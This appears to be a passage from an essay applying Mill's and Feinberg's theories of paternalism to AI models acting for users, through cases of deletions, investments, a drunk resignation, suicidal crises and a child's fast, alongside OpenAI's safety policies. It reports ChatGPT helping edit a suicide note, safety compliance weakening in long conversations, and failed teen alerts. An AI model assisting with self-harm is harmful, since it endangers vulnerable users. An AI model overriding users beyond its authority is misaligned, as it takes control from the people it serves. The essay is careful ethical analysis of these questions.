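An assistant may block a user's action only in a situation close to Mill's bridge, where the danger to her is established and nearly certain, there is no time for a warning to work, and nothing suggests that she already knows about the danger and accepts it. Feinberg's rising standard would allow blocking in more cases, but he too requires a real doubt about whether the choice is hers. Since the assistant acts through access that she gave it for other purposes, it should take the step that she can most easily reverse, such as holding a payment for an hour instead of cancelling it.

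Undoing her action is even harder to justify, because the assistant can usually tell her what is wrong and let her undo it herself. It has a case for undoing the action without her only if the chance to reverse it will run out before she can read the message, for instance if she sent money to a mistyped account number, then boarded a flight, and the transfer can be recalled for only thirty minutes.

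A soft paternalist can't justify interfering with someone's choice on the grounds of her later approval alone. Arneson explains that on Feinberg's view what matters is the quality of her choice now, so her later approval doesn't make the interference any less paternalistic. The woman on the plane would want the money back *now* if she knew about the mistyped number. If she had deliberately sent it to a spendthrift brother, the prospect of her regretting it in ten years wouldn't give anyone a right to recall it.

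Telling someone else is justified only under the same conditions, and only if that person can do something the assistant can't. A message to a sister on another continent might humiliate the woman without making her any safer. Any message should contain only what the recipient needs in order to help. If the woman agreed to such a message beforehand and hasn't changed her mind, the assistant needs much less justification, because it is carrying out her instruction.

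### Forty thousand photographs

A photographer tells his assistant to delete a folder labelled "test copy", which holds 40,000 photographs from twelve years of work. The assistant has checked his other drives and his backup and found no other copy. The deletion would be permanent. The assistant should stop, tell him this, and ask whether to go ahead. If he would give 500 hours of his time to keep the photographs and answering takes him 20 seconds, asking is worthwhile if more than one in 90,000 such requests is a mistake.

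Suppose he replies, "I know it's the only copy. Delete it." The only reason for the pause is gone, and the assistant should delete the folder. It can offer to move the photographs to a bin that empties after thirty days, and he can say no. A hard paternalist might have it keep a hidden copy, on the ground that this would do him no harm. But he may be deleting the photographs because they show someone he wants to forget, in which case a secret copy would defeat his purpose and deceive him.

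The answer changes if he insists because he doesn't believe the warning. If he says the originals are on his old laptop, but the assistant can see that he wiped it in March, he is like Feinberg's pedestrian who thinks the sign at the bridge is a lie. The assistant may show him the record and keep declining until he accepts it. If the assistant has no access to the laptop, he may well be right, and it should do as he says after one clear warning.

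Now suppose that 600 of the photographs come from three weddings, and that the couples have paid for them but not received them. The photographer knows this, is calm, and wants everything deleted. His choice is fully voluntary, but that makes no difference because the loss would fall on the couples, who haven't agreed to it. Refusing him for their sake is not paternalism. The assistant may delete the other 39,400 photographs and refuse to delete those 600 unless the couples consent.

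If the files were a clinic's patient records and the user was destroying them to hide a crime, Mill would let even a private person step in, since nobody has to "look on inactive" while someone prepares a crime. Mill doesn't limit this to cases where there is no time for a warning. But building assistants that act without authority is still dangerous, so it would usually be better for the assistant to refuse and alert whoever is responsible for the records than to lock the user out of his computer.

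### Savings in one share

A 58-year-old woman tells her assistant to put all her savings, $200,000, into one company's shares. Suppose the shares have a 20 per cent chance of tripling in value, a 50 per cent chance of staying the same, and a 30 per cent chance of losing 90 per cent of their value.

| | Shares triple (20%) | No change (50%) | Shares lose 90% (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
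| All $200,000 in the shares | $600,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 | $226,000 |
| $20,000 in the shares, the rest in cash | $240,000 | $200,000 | $182,000 | $202,600 |

Her plan has the higher average, so a warning that she is throwing her money away would be false. An honest assistant would warn her of the 30 per cent chance of being left with $20,000 near retirement, and would mention the smaller purchase. Under Mill's rule the assistant could do no more than that, because the harm is uncertain and only she can judge whether a one-in-five chance of $600,000 is worth that risk.

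Feinberg's rules would let the assistant hold the order until she confirmed that she understood the chance of losing nearly everything. Once she had, it should buy the shares. A hard paternalist might cap the purchase at a tenth of her savings, or argue that at 70 she will wish someone had capped it. Arneson points out that an antipaternalist like Feinberg puts the present person in charge of her future interests, so she may choose whether to save for old age.

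The answer changes if she says, wrongly, that the government guarantees the shares. The odds are the same as before, but she hasn't accepted them. The assistant may hold the order while she looks at the evidence, and may decline to place it if she still believes in the guarantee. It shouldn't freeze her account, because she can check the claim with the government or the company in her own time, and the assistant can warn her before she buys the shares elsewhere.

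### A resignation at ten past one

At 1.10 a.m. a man tells his assistant to send his manager a two-line letter resigning from a job he has held for nine years. He mentions five beers, and his messages are full of mistakes that he doesn't usually make. His manager starts work at eight.

The assistant may offer to send the letter at eight in the morning if he confirms it then. Suppose only 20 out of 100 people in his state would want the letter back once they were sober. Waiting spares those 20 from asking for their jobs back and barely affects the other 80, because nobody would have read their letters before eight. If he says no, the assistant may still decline to send it that night, since drink has impaired his judgment and a resignation can be difficult to withdraw. It should tell him that the letter hasn't been sent. If he hasn't replied by eight, the assistant should keep holding the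 letter, because he can still send it later but may not be able to take it back.

Suppose he opens his own mail program and sends the letter himself, and the program gives him thirty seconds to recall it. The assistant can tell him so. He is awake and reading, so there is time to warn him, and on Mill's rule the assistant could recall the letter without asking only if it could show that he was too drunk to reflect. Feinberg's rule is more favourable to a recall, because he can send the letter again in the morning. But recalling it would still be an unauthorised use of his account, and losing a job is serious, but far less so than falling into the river. The assistant certainly shouldn't write to the manager to explain that he was drunk, which might harm him more than the resignation.

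A hard paternalist might hold the letter even after the writer confirms it sober, if jobs are scarce and he has no savings. A soft paternalist would send it once the writer confirmed it sober. The assistant should also send it at 1.10 a.m., without waiting for that confirmation, if it can see that he wrote the letter nine days earlier, at eleven in the morning, and added a note that he would send it on this date. The drink would then have little to do with his decision.

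### An adult in a suicidal crisis

A woman of 34 writes at two in the morning that she is going to kill herself tonight, and asks her assistant to help her write a goodbye letter. She lost her job two days ago and hasn't slept since. Mill might well have said that she is in no state to reflect fully. By Feinberg's rules, her sleeplessness and her recent shock are each a reason to doubt that this is her settled choice. Both Mill and Feinberg would let a stranger who was with her stop her.

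The assistant can decline to write the letter and keep talking to her. It can ask whether she is in immediate danger and who could be with her tonight, and encourage her to call a crisis line or emergency services. According to an OpenAI help page, callers to a crisis line needn't give their names, and a listener who thinks a caller is in immediate danger will try to work with the caller before involving emergency services. An assistant should also try to work with her before telling anyone else. If she refuses all help and still means to act tonight, both doctrines would permit telling someone who could reach her, although the assistant may not know where she is.

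Arneson imagines a man who could restrain his suicidal brother from jumping off a roof, and says that the right of personal sovereignty, taken at face value, forbids it. Soft and hard paternalists would both let the man hold his brother at first, and would disagree only if the brother's choice proved voluntary enough. An assistant with only a few messages to read can rarely know that the choice is voluntary enough, so it should respond to the crisis.

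If the woman writes that she has already hurt herself and then stops answering, the case for telling someone becomes much stronger. The assistant can no longer warn or question her, and she needs help quickly. This is as close as a conversation comes to Mill's bridge, and an assistant that can contact emergency services should contact them.

OpenAI's stated practice is stricter than soft paternalism in one respect and more permissive in another. OpenAI says that it has trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, and that they direct people who express suicidal intent to services such as the 988 line in the United States and Samaritans in Britain. *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) quotes the company's internal slogan, "Treat our adult users like adults". By default the model should not explain how to commit suicide, but it should help an adult write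 a story that depicts a suicide. The default makes no exception for a dying patient whose choice Feinberg might consider voluntary enough. The best defence of this default is that the model can't tell that patient from the woman who hasn't slept.

In August 2025 OpenAI said that human reviewers might tell the police about an imminent threat to other people, but that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement". This is more restraint than Feinberg would require. It matches Mill's distinction between harm to others and harm to oneself, but OpenAI's stated reason was users' privacy, and Mill himself allows others to use force on people too disturbed to reflect.

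OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a later option that depends on consent. An adult user can name another adult as a contact, and that person has a week to accept. If automated monitoring finds signs of a serious danger of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation instead. Trained reviewers then look at the case, aiming to finish within an hour, and decide whether to send the contact a short notice, which contains no details of the chat. The user can remove the contact at any time.

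This is close to what both doctrines would call for when telling someone else, since the user chose the person in advance and learns of a possible message before it is sent. However, it helps only people who have set it up, and Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, warns that someone in a crisis may find setup difficult. An hour is also too long for a woman who has already hurt herself.

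The human review is needed to weed out mistaken alerts before messages go to people's families. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reports OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If monitoring caught all of them and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the rest, about 1,000 of every 2,500 alerts would be mistaken.

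NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She died in February 2025. Complex's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* adds that the chatbot helped edit her suicide note, which neither Feinberg's rules nor the company's stated aims would support. Nobody can know whether she would have confided in a system that might alert her parents. Altman told an interviewer that "experts also aren't sure what to do". Her mother, Laura Reiley, called this "either disingenuous or misinformed", because researchers have been asking for the conversations they need to study the problem.

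Even a good policy fails if the model doesn't follow it. In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports the company's claim that newer models follow its safety policies in roughly 99 per cent of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, against 86 per cent for an earlier model. At 99 per cent, if failures were independent, which they probably aren't, about four in ten conversations of fifty replies would contain at least one failure.

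### A child

A girl says she is 13 and asks for a plan for a five-day water-only fast before a swimming competition. She begs the assistant not to tell her parents. The assistant should refuse, explain why the fast is dangerous and urge her to talk to a parent, a doctor or another adult she trusts. Neither Mill's rule nor Feinberg's protects a child's choice like this one, so hard paternalism isn't needed to justify the refusal.

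Telling a parent about her plan is also easier to justify than telling someone about an adult's, because the parent is already responsible for her. Her wish for secrecy still matters, and reporting every skipped lunch would teach her to hide things. But a five-day fast is dangerous enough to override that wish. If there is reason to think a parent is behind the plan, the assistant should instead direct her to another adult who can protect her.

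If she were 19, the assistant would warn her and ask what she knew, and might decline to write the plan, but it should not contact her parents. Her messages could be the same at either age. Altman wrote in 2025 that OpenAI was building a system to estimate users' ages and would treat a user as under 18 when in doubt. It might ask for identification in some countries, which Altman admitted was a loss of privacy for adults. Treating users as minors when in doubt works like Feinberg's rebuttable presumption, except that it makes the adult prove her age. Feinberg was reluctant to place the burden of proof on John Doe, though having to prove one's age is less insulting than having to prove one's sanity.

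Altman promised that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of a minor with suicidal thoughts, and the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents and harm was imminent. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version that the company applies automatically to users it believes to be 13 to 17. Parents who link their accounts receive notices in a limited range of high-risk situations, and the company was adding notices about eating disorders. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* lists requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret among the subjects that need extra care, and the company aims neither to condescend to teenagers nor to treat them as adults.

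These policies fit both doctrines well, apart from the abrupt change at 18 that Grill complained of. If a user sends a desperate message the day before her eighteenth birthday, she is covered by a promise to contact her parents. If she sends the same message the day after her birthday, the system contacts nobody unless she has arranged it. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports another rule based on age, which withholds practical information about weapons from teenagers even if the question "appears harmless". That rule mainly protects other people, so it isn't paternalism.

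People disagree about how well the protections work. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) describes tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. The institute inferred that alerts depend on a user's history and not on how serious a message is. That would be a mistake, because only the seriousness of the danger justifies telling anyone. ChatGPT also failed to give more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the testers thought necessary. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when testers said that they were 13.

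The institute gets some of its funding from makers of the products it assesses, though it says it keeps full editorial control. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports OpenAI's reply that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, so most of the testing may have ended too soon. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) adds that a California law, which OpenAI endorsed, will require crisis referrals, parental alerts and age checks from July 2027. The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide.
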